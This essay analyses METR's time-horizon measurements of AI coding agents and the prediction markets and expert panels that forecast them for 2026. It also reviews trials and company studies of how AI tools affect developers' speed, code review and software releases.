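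For randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the same researcher thought the horizon was a half or a third as long as on METR's suite. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks assigned by its own employees than on METR's original ones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and author Ramez Naam (2026) found a much larger gap in company data: at 80 per cent success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times longer than the one OpenAI observed internally and 41 times longer than Google's. Faisal gives the internal figures as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine at Google.

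The gap is probably real but smaller than those ratios suggest. Naam compared the companies' data with horizons that METR had not measured, but which were calculated from a general index of benchmark scores. He also used the 80 per cent level, where unclear or impossible assignments lower the horizon most. If one assignment in ten were impossible for any agent, the 50 per cent horizon on the GPT-5 curve would fall from 137 minutes to 104, and the 80 per cent horizon would fall from 25 minutes to 11. If one in five were impossible, no agent could reach 80 per cent on tasks of any length. Naam answers the objection about impossible tasks in his essay, and they could hardly account for a factor of 33 by themselves. Still, a developer's real work includes unclear requests, which METR's suite leaves out by design.

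### What a horizon means for a developer's job

An eight-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can work alone for eight hours or do everything a developer does in a day. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would. METR still counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as one-hour tasks, because different people could do them at the same time. A typical long task is more like finding a fault in a complicated system, where each repair uncovers another problem.

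The people whom METR times are also new to the code. METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors and says that someone familiar with the project would probably be faster. Suppose a task takes a contractor four hours, two of them spent learning how the code works. An agent that completes it saves a developer who already knows the code only two hours. The developer's other work, such as agreeing on requirements with colleagues, is not in the suite. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

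On the other hand, METR's time horizon doesn't account for the help a developer can give. Grugett's standard for small features was 90 per cent success, and he resolved his market YES a month before GPT-5 came out. On METR's curve, GPT-5 reaches 90 per cent success only on tasks that take a person about nine minutes. The features in the Manifold trials would presumably have taken longer, but the developers there could ask for corrections, so both findings can be right.

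If a task would take a developer *T* hours and an agent succeeds with probability *p*, using the agent saves time on average only if describing the task and checking the result take less than *p* × *T* hours. For a five-hour task with an even chance of success, the limit is two and a half hours. This assumes that the developer can recognise a failure and must then do the whole task by hand. A time horizon helps to estimate *p* for tasks of a given length, but METR has had to study checking time separately, by observing developers at work.

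## Markets and expert panels on METR's time horizon for 2026

At the start of 2026, extrapolating METR's past measurements gave a 50 per cent horizon of between 22 and 120 hours by the end of the year, depending on where the trend line began. Traders on Manifold forecast a little under 22 hours, and METR's staff and the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast only slightly more. A measurement METR published on 20 February suggested that all of these forecasters had forecast too low a figure.

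### From a ladder of prices to a doubling time

Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* has 18 thresholds, from 6 hours to 50. Each resolves YES if METR measures a longer 50 per cent horizon for any AI system by the end of the year. By 1 February 2026, 30 people had traded Ṁ9,000 on it. They gave a 53 per cent chance to a horizon of more than 20 hours and 45 per cent to more than 21, so their median was about 20.4 hours. The middle half of their distribution ran from 15 hours to 31.

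To compare these prices with METR's trend, one has to convert hours into a speed. If the record starts at H₀ and reaches H₁ after *m* months, then

doubling time = m / log₂(H₁ / H₀)

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025, held the record at 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original tasks. Reaching the traders' median of 20.4 hours by the deadline, 13.2 months after that release, would take 2.08 doublings, or one every 6.3 months. But METR (2026) had published revised tasks on 29 January, three days before these prices, and Opus 4.5's time horizon on those was 5 hours 20 minutes. Starting from that figure, reaching the same median would take 1.93 doublings, or one every 6.8 months.

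| Horizon above | Price of YES | Doubling time needed from 4 h 49 | From 5 h 20 | From 5 h 20, if METR takes a month to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 71% | 7.6 months | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| 20 hours | 53% | 6.4 | 6.9 | 6.4 |
| 24 hours | 34% | 5.7 | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| 32 hours | 23% | 4.8 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| 40 hours | 14% | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| 50 hours | 5% | 3.9 | 4.1 | 3.8 |

Each price is the probability traders gave to a doubling time shorter than those in its row. The traders' median is close to METR's trend since 2019, which has a doubling time of 6.4 months on the revised tasks. The trend since 2023 has a doubling time of 4.3 months, and extending it from Opus 4.5 gives a forecast of 40 to 45 hours. Traders gave that a 9 to 14 per cent chance.

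Some traders believed in a faster trend than their prices implied. One, who remembered a seven-month doubling time, thought the ladder looked optimistic. It was only slightly optimistic by that standard, since a seven-month doubling time would have taken Opus 4.5's original figure to 18 hours. Bayesian, the ladder's creator, replied that doubling times had been closer to 4.5 to 5 months, and the trader accepted the correction. Doubling at that rate would give 30 to 37 hours, yet YES on "above 32" cost only 0.23.

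The median is also less exact than it looks. The price falls by 6.5 points per hour between 18 and 22 hours, but by only about one point per hour between 24 and 30. Nobody has a good reason to think 21 hours is five times as likely as 27, so the steep drop probably comes from people betting on single thresholds. Someone had also offered to buy up to Ṁ10,000 of YES at 59 per cent, which is more than the market's entire volume. The 19-hour threshold was also priced at 59 per cent. If the offer was for that threshold, one person's money was supporting the price in the middle of the range.

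### Publication delays and missing measurements

Measurement timing is a better reason for a low price than doubts about the agents. The ladder counts only what METR has measured by the end of the year, and METR may not get to a strong model released in December before then.

According to METR's dated log, it added Opus 4.6 to its chart 15 days after release and Opus 4.5 after 25 days, but took nearly eight weeks to add GPT-5.2 and eleven to add Gemini 3 Pro. It also skips some models and warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable ones. The traders' median implies a doubling time of 6.3 months if the last model that counts is released one month before the deadline, and 5.8 months if it is released two months before. The median would be consistent with a 4.3-month doubling time only if traders expected METR to measure no models released after early August.

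METR might also have had no usable number to publish, because it was running out of tasks that agents failed. According to a comment on Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by February 2026, per METR?*, METR had calculated a horizon of only 16 hours even when it counted a task as solved if any agent had solved it in any run. Estimates for individual agents were already very imprecise. On the original tasks, the upper end of METR's interval for Opus 4.5 was about 21 hours, 4.4 times its estimate. The interval for a model already on sale therefore included the level that traders were forecasting for the end of 2026.

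The ladder's rules don't cover what happens if METR doesn't publish a number. If Bayesian cancelled the market, traders would get their mana back, so the prices would reflect what they expected if METR did publish. If Bayesian used the last official record, the prices would be lower than those expectations. Suppose there was a 40 per cent chance that METR would stop publishing while the record was still below 20 hours. A price of 53 per cent for more than 20 hours would then imply an 88 per cent chance (0.53 / 0.6) if METR kept publishing. The median in that case would be about 27 hours, where the ladder's price is 30 per cent (half of 60), and reaching it would require a doubling time of 5.6 months. Traders can't have believed quite this, because they put 71 per cent on more than 16 hours, which is higher than the 60 per cent chance of any new number.

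Cancellation also skews the prices, because METR was most likely to run out of tasks if agents improved quickly. A trader might give agents an even chance of passing 30 hours, and expect METR to produce no number in half of the cases where they do and a tenth of the cases where they don't. For that trader, the chance of YES if the market resolves is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.45), or 36 per cent. A trader could therefore have been more confident in the agents than the ladder's prices implied and still have found its upper rungs only slightly underpriced.

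### METR's staff and Ajeya Cotra

Late in 2025, someone at METR polled colleagues on the same question. On average, twelve people gave a 68 per cent chance that the horizon would exceed 16 hours by the end of 2026, and ten gave a 29 per cent chance that it would exceed 32 hours. About half the respondents were technical researchers, and the pollster thought the group might expect slightly faster progress than METR's staff as a whole. The pollster asked them to assume that METR would still be reporting something like its existing measure. The chance that the question would resolve unambiguously was only around 60 per cent.

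Interpolating between the two answers on a logarithmic scale gives a median of about 22 hours. The staff's forecast was bolder than it now seems, because the poll was already on Manifold by 16 December, three days before METR published its result for Opus 4.5. The official record was still GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 2 hours 42 minutes, and reaching 22 hours from there by the end of 2026 requires three doublings of about 4.4 months each. However, some of the staff may have seen the Opus 4.5 result early, and starting from that result, the forecast requires a doubling only every 6 months.

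By 1 February, traders knew about the Opus 4.5 result and METR's revised tasks, yet they priced the same two thresholds at 71 and 23 per cent, close to the staff's numbers. Perhaps they relied on the poll, which someone had pasted into the comments under the ladder, without adjusting for how much the record had risen.

In her forecast of 14 January, Cotra reasoned that horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, a pace that would bring the record to somewhat under 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 hours because recent progress might be faster. She gave a 20 per cent chance of less than 15 hours and a 20 per cent chance of more than about 40, though she expected METR to have trouble measuring a horizon that long.

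Starting from Opus 4.5's original figure, the time horizon would have to double every 5.7 months to reach Cotra's median forecast, and every 4.3 months to reach her 40-hour level. She therefore gave METR's trend since 2023 about a one-in-five chance of continuing or speeding up, while traders gave it about one in seven. Both treated the slower long-run trend as the default and the faster one as a possibility, although the faster one had already lasted three years.

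### The slow autumn and the jump in February

The caution arose because METR's published record hardly moved in the autumn of 2025. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November, had a horizon only 18 per cent longer than that of GPT-5, released in August. At that pace, doubling takes about 14 months. On 2 November, shortly before that result, Manifold's market *Will the METR long-horizons have a >6 month doubling time* already implied an 84 per cent chance that the doubling time would exceed six months over some four-month stretch before 2026. However, only 16 people had traded, for Ṁ522 in all.

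The slowdown also appears in Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, on the best horizon of any model released by 31 August. Its creator listed the doubling time, counted from GPT-5, that matched each boundary between answers. The same method turns the traders' medians into speeds:

| Date | Traders | Volume | Median horizon | Implied doubling time from GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
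| 13 September 2025 | 13 | Ṁ2,380 | 11.5 hours | 5.5 months |
| 16 December 2025 | 26 | Ṁ6,794 | 9.0 hours | 6.5 months |
| 7 February 2026 | 32 | Ṁ9,200 | 12.7 hours | 5.2 months |

The December median was a poor forecast of the time horizon of agents then available. Opus 4.5 had been out for three weeks, and METR would measure its horizon at twice GPT-5's. Traders could have tried the model themselves, but they based their prices on METR's latest published result.

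Most of the rise in the February median came from the higher starting point rather than from renewed optimism. To get from Opus 4.5's revised 5 hours 20 minutes to 12.7 hours by the end of August, the time horizon has to double only every 7.3 months. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 two days before these prices, and on 20 February METR estimated its time horizon at 14.5 hours, so an agent already on sale at the time of the forecast had beaten the median for August.

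The surprise was even larger in the market on models released by the end of February. Before the result, Manifold gave a 57 per cent chance to 6 to 8 hours, 25 per cent to 4 to 6, and 13 per cent to 8 to 16. The market had 67 traders and a volume of Ṁ49,000. These prices were sensible at the time, because extending the trend since 2019 to the end of February gives about 7.5 hours, and even the trend since 2024 gives only about 11. Opus 4.6's time horizon was above every trend line METR had drawn.

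By 8 March, 91 people had traded Ṁ89,000, and the price of 8 to 16 hours was 92 per cent. After METR's announcement, 16 hours or more had still been trading at 25 per cent. A bot that trades on Manifold commented that this was too high, because METR would have to revise its estimate upwards or another February model would have to do better. METR's 95 per cent interval extended to 98 hours, the bot noted, but the market went by the estimate itself. On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its statistics, which lowered the estimate to about 12 hours. The old and new estimates both fell between 8 and 16 hours, but if the boundary between answers had been at 13 hours, the correction would have changed the winner.

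Two days after that correction, Cotra withdrew her forecast, ten months before it was due. She now found it implausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks by December, since the time horizon would only have to double once from 12 hours in almost eleven months. She guessed that the true horizon would exceed 100 hours, which implies a doubling about every 3.5 months, but she doubted that METR could build tasks that could measure it.

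The 12-hour estimate alone didn't require such a large change. If Opus 4.6's horizon was really 5.3 hours, the bottom of METR's interval, a 24-hour median for December still implied a doubling every 5 months. Cotra had other evidence, including the long tasks in METR's suite that Opus 4.6 had solved. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler and moved SimCity to a new platform, each of which would take a person weeks or months. Those projects had unusually precise specifications, so they are weaker evidence about METR's less precisely specified tasks.

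Cotra also wondered whether a time horizon of several weeks is meaningful. A month-long project is fairly easy to divide among people, who often benefit from writing down how the parts fit together, whereas a one-hour task such as debugging a failing test is nearly impossible to divide because each step depends on the one before. If long projects are only collections of shorter ones, agents that reliably finish 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't fully work, since dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself be a two-month task. One of her colleagues suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need. Going from 50 to 100 hours may therefore be much easier for agents than going from 5 to 10, in which case forecasts from a trend fitted to short tasks would be too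 low.

### A market on the speed itself

Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* spares traders the conversion. It matches a question in AI Digest's forecasting survey for 2026, and the forecaster Eli Lifland has the final say on the outcome. On 8 March, after the Opus 4.6 result, 63 people had traded Ṁ41,000 on it:

| Doubling time | Price |
|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 18% |
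| 3 to 3.5 | 18% |
| 3.5 to 4 | 17% |
| 4 to 4.5 | 17% |
| 4.5 to 5 | 8% |
| 5 to 6 | 10% |
| 6 to 7 | 6% |
| Over 7 | 5% |

The median is about 3.9 months. Five weeks earlier, the ladder's median had implied more than six, which traders in this market thought had only about a one in nine chance. Some of the gap arises because the ladder depends on a single record at the end of the year, whereas this market uses a line through several records. Under the survey's method, the line covers every model that set a record in the 12 months up to the latest record. One trader calculated that if METR published nothing after Opus 4.6, the line would run through seven models and give 3.7 months. The result therefore already reflected fast progress during 2025, and slow progress in 2026 would take time to change it.

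The fitted line confused people who thought in terms of the final horizon. One trader, who expected a horizon of 19 to 24 hours by December, divided 19 hours by 4 hours 49 minutes to get 3.94, took the base-2 logarithm to get 1.98, and asked whether this meant a doubling time of one month. Another trader explained that 1.98 is the number of doublings in the year, so each would take about six months. Anyone who traded on that mistake would have bought the answer with the fastest doubling time, even though their own forecast implied one of the slowest.

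METR's January revision also affected this market. A trader pointed out that it had raised the scores for late 2025, which made further growth in 2026 harder. A three-month doubling time would require the record to rise from 5 hours 20 minutes to about 85 hours in a year. Before Opus 4.6, a trader called jim had offered to buy the answer "under 3 months" at 7 per cent, and another trader, Bayesian, had taken the other side. By March that answer was trading at 18 per cent.

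jim's side of the argument was that doubling times were themselves getting shorter, so anyone who expected the latest one to persist was not thinking hard enough. METR had tested a curve of that kind in its March 2025 paper and found that a steady exponential fitted much better. But the test included no model released after that month, and METR's doubling times since then have been shorter the later the starting year. The evidence was better for jim's view than a price of 7 per cent suggests.

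Mistakes in the human times affect a question about the doubling time less than they affect a ladder. ErnestScribbler found that they can shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3 while changing the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. An agent with a measured horizon of 20 hours might therefore have a true horizon of 9 hours or 46 hours, and the ladder's prices at those levels were about 94 and 8 per cent. A 10 per cent error in a doubling time of 3.9 months gives a range of 3.5 to 4.3 months, which still spans two of the market's half-month intervals, so those intervals were finer than METR's data could separate.

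### The 80 per cent horizon in April 2026

The 80 per cent horizon is several times shorter than the 50 per cent one, so it falls in a range of task lengths where METR has plenty of tasks. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project began to rely on it for its forecasts, and a trader on Manifold urged others to pay more attention to it. Two groups forecast it within about a week of each other in April.

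Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon* is a question from the forecasting contest of the blog Astral Codex Ten. It resolves the same way as a Metaculus question on whether METR will estimate an 80 per cent horizon of at least three hours during 2026. A bot had commented that 59 per cent seemed reasonable, since an agent with a 99 per cent chance of getting each step right has only a 74 per cent chance of getting through 30 steps. The bot conceded that agents were getting better at catching and correcting their own mistakes, which weakens the calculation because an agent that repairs an error can still complete the task. The price on Manifold was 79 per cent on 25 March, with 68 traders and Ṁ15,000 in volume, and 86 per cent on 19 April, with 70 traders and Ṁ19,000.

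The other group was a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record) and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of the panel that ran from 20 April to 11 May. When the survey began, the longest 80 per cent horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

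The traders and the experts disagreed a good deal, even though both forecasts seem to point to about three hours. A median of 3.4 hours means that the typical expert saw somewhat more than an even chance of reaching three. If that expert saw a two-in-three chance of a result within a factor of 1.65 of the median (about 2.1 to 5.6 hours), the chance of three hours or more would be 60 per cent. To match the traders' 86 per cent, the same expert would have to be 80 per cent sure of a result between 2.9 and 3.9 hours, which is a very narrow range for a forecast eight months ahead.

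The traders had the better case. The horizon had to double once, from 1.5 hours to 3, in the remaining 8.4 months, which is slower than any trend METR had published. The experts' median corresponds to a doubling every 7.1 months, nearly the rate in METR's first paper on the subject. At the rate since 2023, the horizon would have reached about 5.8 hours. One trader on Manifold had noted that a line drawn from o3 or GPT-5 ended slightly below three hours, so the answer depended on the starting point. METR might also have stopped publishing, but this risk gave traders little reason to lower the price, because they would get their mana back if Metaculus annulled its question for that reason.

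On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with an 80 per cent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. That was six minutes above the threshold in the Astral Codex Ten question, and it came almost eight months before the deadline. In March, a correction by METR had lowered Opus 4.6's 50 per cent horizon by about a sixth. A correction a quarter of that size would have put Mythos Preview below the threshold. However, the question requires only that METR make such an estimate during 2026, so a later correction shouldn't undo a YES.

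With this result, the time horizon had already grown by nearly as much as panel members had forecast for the whole year. The result was above the public's median forecast and 18 minutes below the experts'. The survey stayed open for three more days, so the last people to answer could have looked up the new figure.

The panel's longer-term forecasts are hard to reconcile with its shorter-term ones. The median expert gave an even chance that an AI model would achieve 80 per cent success on software tasks of eight hours or more by the end of 2030. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the public 2037. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours takes one and a quarter doublings. At the experts' rate for 2026, that would happen in the autumn of 2027, but their 2030 answer implies more than three years per doubling, a fivefold slowdown. The two medians may come from different people.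 Some panellists may also have noticed that tasks "of eight hours or more" include much longer ones, at which an agent with an eight-hour horizon would usually do worse. Neither explanation seems large enough to account for the slowdown.

### The new tasks and the state of each question

METR's official chart did not change for months after 8 May. By early September, METR had added nothing to its log, and its list of recent models without a horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues reported results from a new, longer set of tasks. According to Faisal, GPT-6 Astra could now finish about a working week's work.

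Whether such a result counts depends on rules that people wrote before the new tasks existed:

| Question | Rule on a change of tasks | Position under the rules on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best 50% horizon, models released by February | Use METR's most comprehensive set | 8 to 16 hours, from Opus 4.6 |
| Best 50% horizon, models released by August | Use METR's headline result; cancel if the new tasks are too different to compare | Trading closed on 31 October; Mythos Preview is the last model on the old tasks |
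| Best 50% horizon in 2026 (the ladder) | None | Runs to 31 December; rungs that METR has passed can resolve early |
| Doubling time in 2026 | Use new tasks if they are a "clear successor" of comparable difficulty | Lifland decides after 31 December |
| 80% horizon of three hours | None; follow Metaculus | Condition met on 8 May |

Under the August market's rules, METR had two months after the end of August to publish, and the new results came three weeks after that deadline. The outcome therefore depends on Mythos Preview. METR added that model with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so its estimate was presumably above 16 hours. In February, traders had put 21 per cent on that range. The creator could still have cancelled the market if METR no longer had a usable headline figure. A trader who had read the staff poll called a 40 per cent chance of ambiguity "pretty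 bad".

A horizon of 40 hours would settle every rung of the ladder up to 36 hours as YES, including those at 24 and 30 hours, which were priced at 0.34 and 0.27 in February. The 40-hour rung could depend on whether "about a work week" means 39 hours or 41. Comparing the new tasks with the old ones is a harder problem, because an hour on one set may not equal an hour on the other. When METR revised its tasks in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent, though the model had not changed. If the November tasks raised GPT-6 Astra's horizon by as much, its 40 hours would be about 26 on the January tasks, and the rungs from 30 to 36 hours would be NO. The ladder's wording favours using METR's number without adjustment, since the question is only what METR has measured.

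Lifland has the harder decision of whether the new tasks are comparable to the old ones. The reported doubling time of roughly 3.6 months would fall in the third-fastest answer, close to the traders' median of 3.9. The new tasks can give a fair figure only if METR has also run the record-setting models of the past 12 months on them. A line that joined old scores for the earlier models to new scores for the later ones would count any difference between the task sets as progress. If Lifland decides that the new tasks are not comparable, the line has to end with Mythos Preview in April, at a horizon that METR itself called unreliable.

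## Forecast and measured effects on developers' productivity

Agents' benchmark scores and time horizons rose quickly from 2023 onwards, and most people who forecast the effect on working developers expected a large gain in speed. But in METR's randomised trial in early 2025, experienced developers took longer with AI than without it. Studies published in 2026 mostly found gains, ranging from a few per cent to well over double, depending on whether the researchers counted hours, pull requests, releases or users.

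### METR's 2025 trial

Many earlier experiments used artificial exercises. In one, developers with AI help wrote a very basic web server 56 per cent faster, but models had probably seen many such servers in training. METR wanted to test AI on work that developers meant to do anyway. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 regular contributors to large, well-known open-source projects. On average, the projects were ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. The developers had typically worked on their projects for about five years, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

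The trial went as follows:

- Each developer listed real issues from the project, mostly work of two hours or less, and estimated how long each would take with AI and without it.
- For each issue, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI.
- If the coin allowed AI, the developer could choose any tool, or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.
- The developer submitted a pull request, made any changes the reviewer wanted, and reported the total time. Screen recordings let METR check who had used AI.

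Developers defined the issues before the coin flips, so they could not save the easy ones for AI or raise their apparent output by splitting work into smaller pieces.

The researchers also described the design to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, asked them to predict the result, and paid more for closer guesses. For an issue that would take 100 minutes without AI, the forecasts and the result were:

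| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The developers completed 246 issues, 136 of them with AI allowed. The confidence interval for the 19 per cent slowdown runs from 2 to 39 per cent, so the true effect may have been small, but a speedup close to any of the forecasts is very unlikely. A simple comparison of average times gives a larger slowdown, 34 per cent. The researchers' estimate is lower because it adjusts for the slightly harder issues that random assignment happened to put in the AI group.

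The developers were fairly good at predicting which issues would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. They specifically misjudged the effect of AI, and they hardly changed their minds after finishing the work. If a forecasting question had relied on their reports, its answer would have differed from the measured effect by about 39 percentage points.

### Why AI slowed these developers down

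Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their code so well that AI could add little, and they slowed down more on the issues they knew best. The projects were large and complex, and contributors followed unwritten conventions, which a model could not read. The tools were also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. The fifth cause was over-optimism, since people who expect a tool to help will keep using it when it doesn't.

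In the recordings, developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. Evidence for any one cause is weak, however, because dividing 246 issues into groups leaves few in each.

The 44 per cent of developers who had used Cursor before slowed down by about as much as the others, and the researchers saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. This makes inexperience a less likely explanation for the slowdown, but it doesn't rule out benefits from longer practice.

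The researchers warned against applying the result to other settings, such as small new projects or unfamiliar code. The result also became outdated quickly. One participant, who works on the code of the forum LessWrong, wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that AI might well have slowed them down a few months earlier, but this was much harder to believe of the newer models.

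### The second trial and the missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 codebases. By February 2026, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the original developers' time by 18 per cent (with an interval from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more) and the new developers' time by 4 per cent (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more), though both intervals include zero.

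METR considered the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one admitted avoiding issues that would take AI two hours and a person twenty. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which made it easier to decline to take part.

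If developers hold back the tasks that AI would speed up most, the measured effect can be much smaller than the true one. Suppose AI saves 4 per cent of the time on submitted tasks, but developers hold back a fifth of their work, on which it would save 80 per cent. Across all their work, the saving would be 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 80, or about 19 per cent. METR therefore thought its estimates were probably lower bounds, and that AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before. But it called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

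*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an independent reanalysis, found speedups of 5 to 25 per cent depending on the task and the developer. The overall speedup was 20 per cent when its author gave more weight to the cases where AI helped most. This reweighting corrects for some of the selection bias, but it cannot account for tasks that developers never submitted.

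The refusals show that developers like the tools, and perhaps that the tools make work less tiring, since people turned down money to avoid doing half their work without AI. They are weaker evidence that the tools make developers faster, because most of the developers in the first trial liked tools that slowed them down. METR also had trouble measuring developers' hours, because they now often worked on something else while an agent ran.

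### Patches that pass the tests but not the review

When the first trial began, the best models could solve 40 to 52 per cent of SWE-bench Verified on their own, which was a good reason to expect a speedup. The benchmark scores code by whether it passes hidden tests, but a project's maintainers also have to work with the code afterwards. METR (2026) therefore asked four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, whether they would merge the agents' work.

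The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 issues, written by five models, of which the oldest was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but a small sample of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 per cent. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model whose patches the maintainers would merge for 34 per cent of the issues scored 50.

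Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 points below the benchmark's. METR concluded that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that pass the tests. Some of the rejected patches had only stylistic faults, such as long-winded code that ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else or did not fix the issue. GPT-5's code was considerably messier than that of Anthropic's models.

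The review was lenient about missing tests, which METR told the maintainers to ignore. But it was harsh in giving each agent only one attempt and no comments, since human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore did not treat the gap as a limit on what agents can do. Copilot's pull requests to .NET did go through review and revision, and maintainers merged about two-thirds of them.

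It is less clear whether the gap was growing. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark's, but the difference shrank to 4 points, well within the margin of error, when METR counted only models that had set records. The study supports discounting benchmark scores by about half for models up to late 2025, but it has no data on the models that later scored above 90 per cent.

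### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so the researchers regard its results as an upper bound for the industry.

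The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they first used AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same in those months. Starting to use AI raised output by about 12 per cent. The gain grew as developers used AI more, and reached 46 per cent at the April 2026 level of use, which is about half of the total increase in proportional terms.

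The other half came in the same months for users and non-users. It could reflect pressure from the target or AI that affected everyone, such as automated reviewers. Two stricter methods, which compared each new user only with people who had not yet started, produced even lower estimates of AI's effect, 14 and 18 per cent, neither clearly different from zero. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that builds up over time. Their main figure is close to that of an earlier study, in which 16,223 Microsoft engineers opened roughly 40 per cent more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most.

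The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not inflate the count by making smaller ones. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain in pull requests. Those for new features and bug fixes increased more than the total, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or faults in new AI-written code.

The gain was 44 per cent in repositories created since 2022 and 12 per cent in older ones, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. This fits METR's first trial, in which AI did not help developers who had worked for years on old projects. The newer repositories also used more modern programming languages and tools, so age may not be the whole explanation.

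Most of the burden fell on reviewers. The company's pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that a person commented on in writing fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Spending on Claude Code reached $856 per developer in April, or roughly $19 per pull request.

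Even so, developers did not revert a larger share of changes than before, and fixes after merging did not become more common. This is the best evidence that quality held up, but developers can revert a faulty change only if someone notices the fault, and fewer people were now reading the code. Structural problems may also take more than a few months to appear.

The same decline in review is less clear in open-source AI projects. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), people reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests without detectable AI use, and the share was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with it. The gap disappears when contributors are weighted more equally, so a few prolific users of AI may account for it.

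### From commits to releases

Pull requests are still an intermediate product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through three generations of tools and compared them with similar developers who had not adopted them. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the gain to 140 per cent, and agents that work alone brought it to 180 per cent.

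The gain shrank at each later stage. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, written for MIT's business school, reports that developers started 50 per cent more projects and made 30 per cent more releases. Agents that work alone cannot release software, and the economists did not estimate their effect on releases. The 30 per cent figure presumably excludes these agents, so it is fairer to compare it with the 140 per cent figure, though the drop is still very large.

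The economists attribute it to the work that people still do by hand, such as reviewing, testing and deciding what to ship. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In the standard formula with that elasticity, output is

Y = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

if the AI-assisted work *A* and the human work *H* count equally, which is an assumption made here for simplicity. Both start at 1. If *A* rises to 2.8, a gain of 180 per cent, and *H* stays the same, output rises by 24 per cent. If AI made the coding instantaneous, output would still rise by only 26 per cent. By this reasoning, better coding agents add little until they, or other tools, also speed up what happens after the code exists.

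The economists found more new apps on four app marketplaces but no increase in total use. That suggests many of the new apps have few users or none. But people have limited time to spend on apps, so total use could stay flat even if the new apps were better than those they displaced. An app someone builds for their own use also adds almost nothing to a download count, however useful it is to them.

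### METR's study of Anthropic

AI companies have the strongest models and the most practice using them. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. Their main measure was an Anthropic version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmark scores into one.

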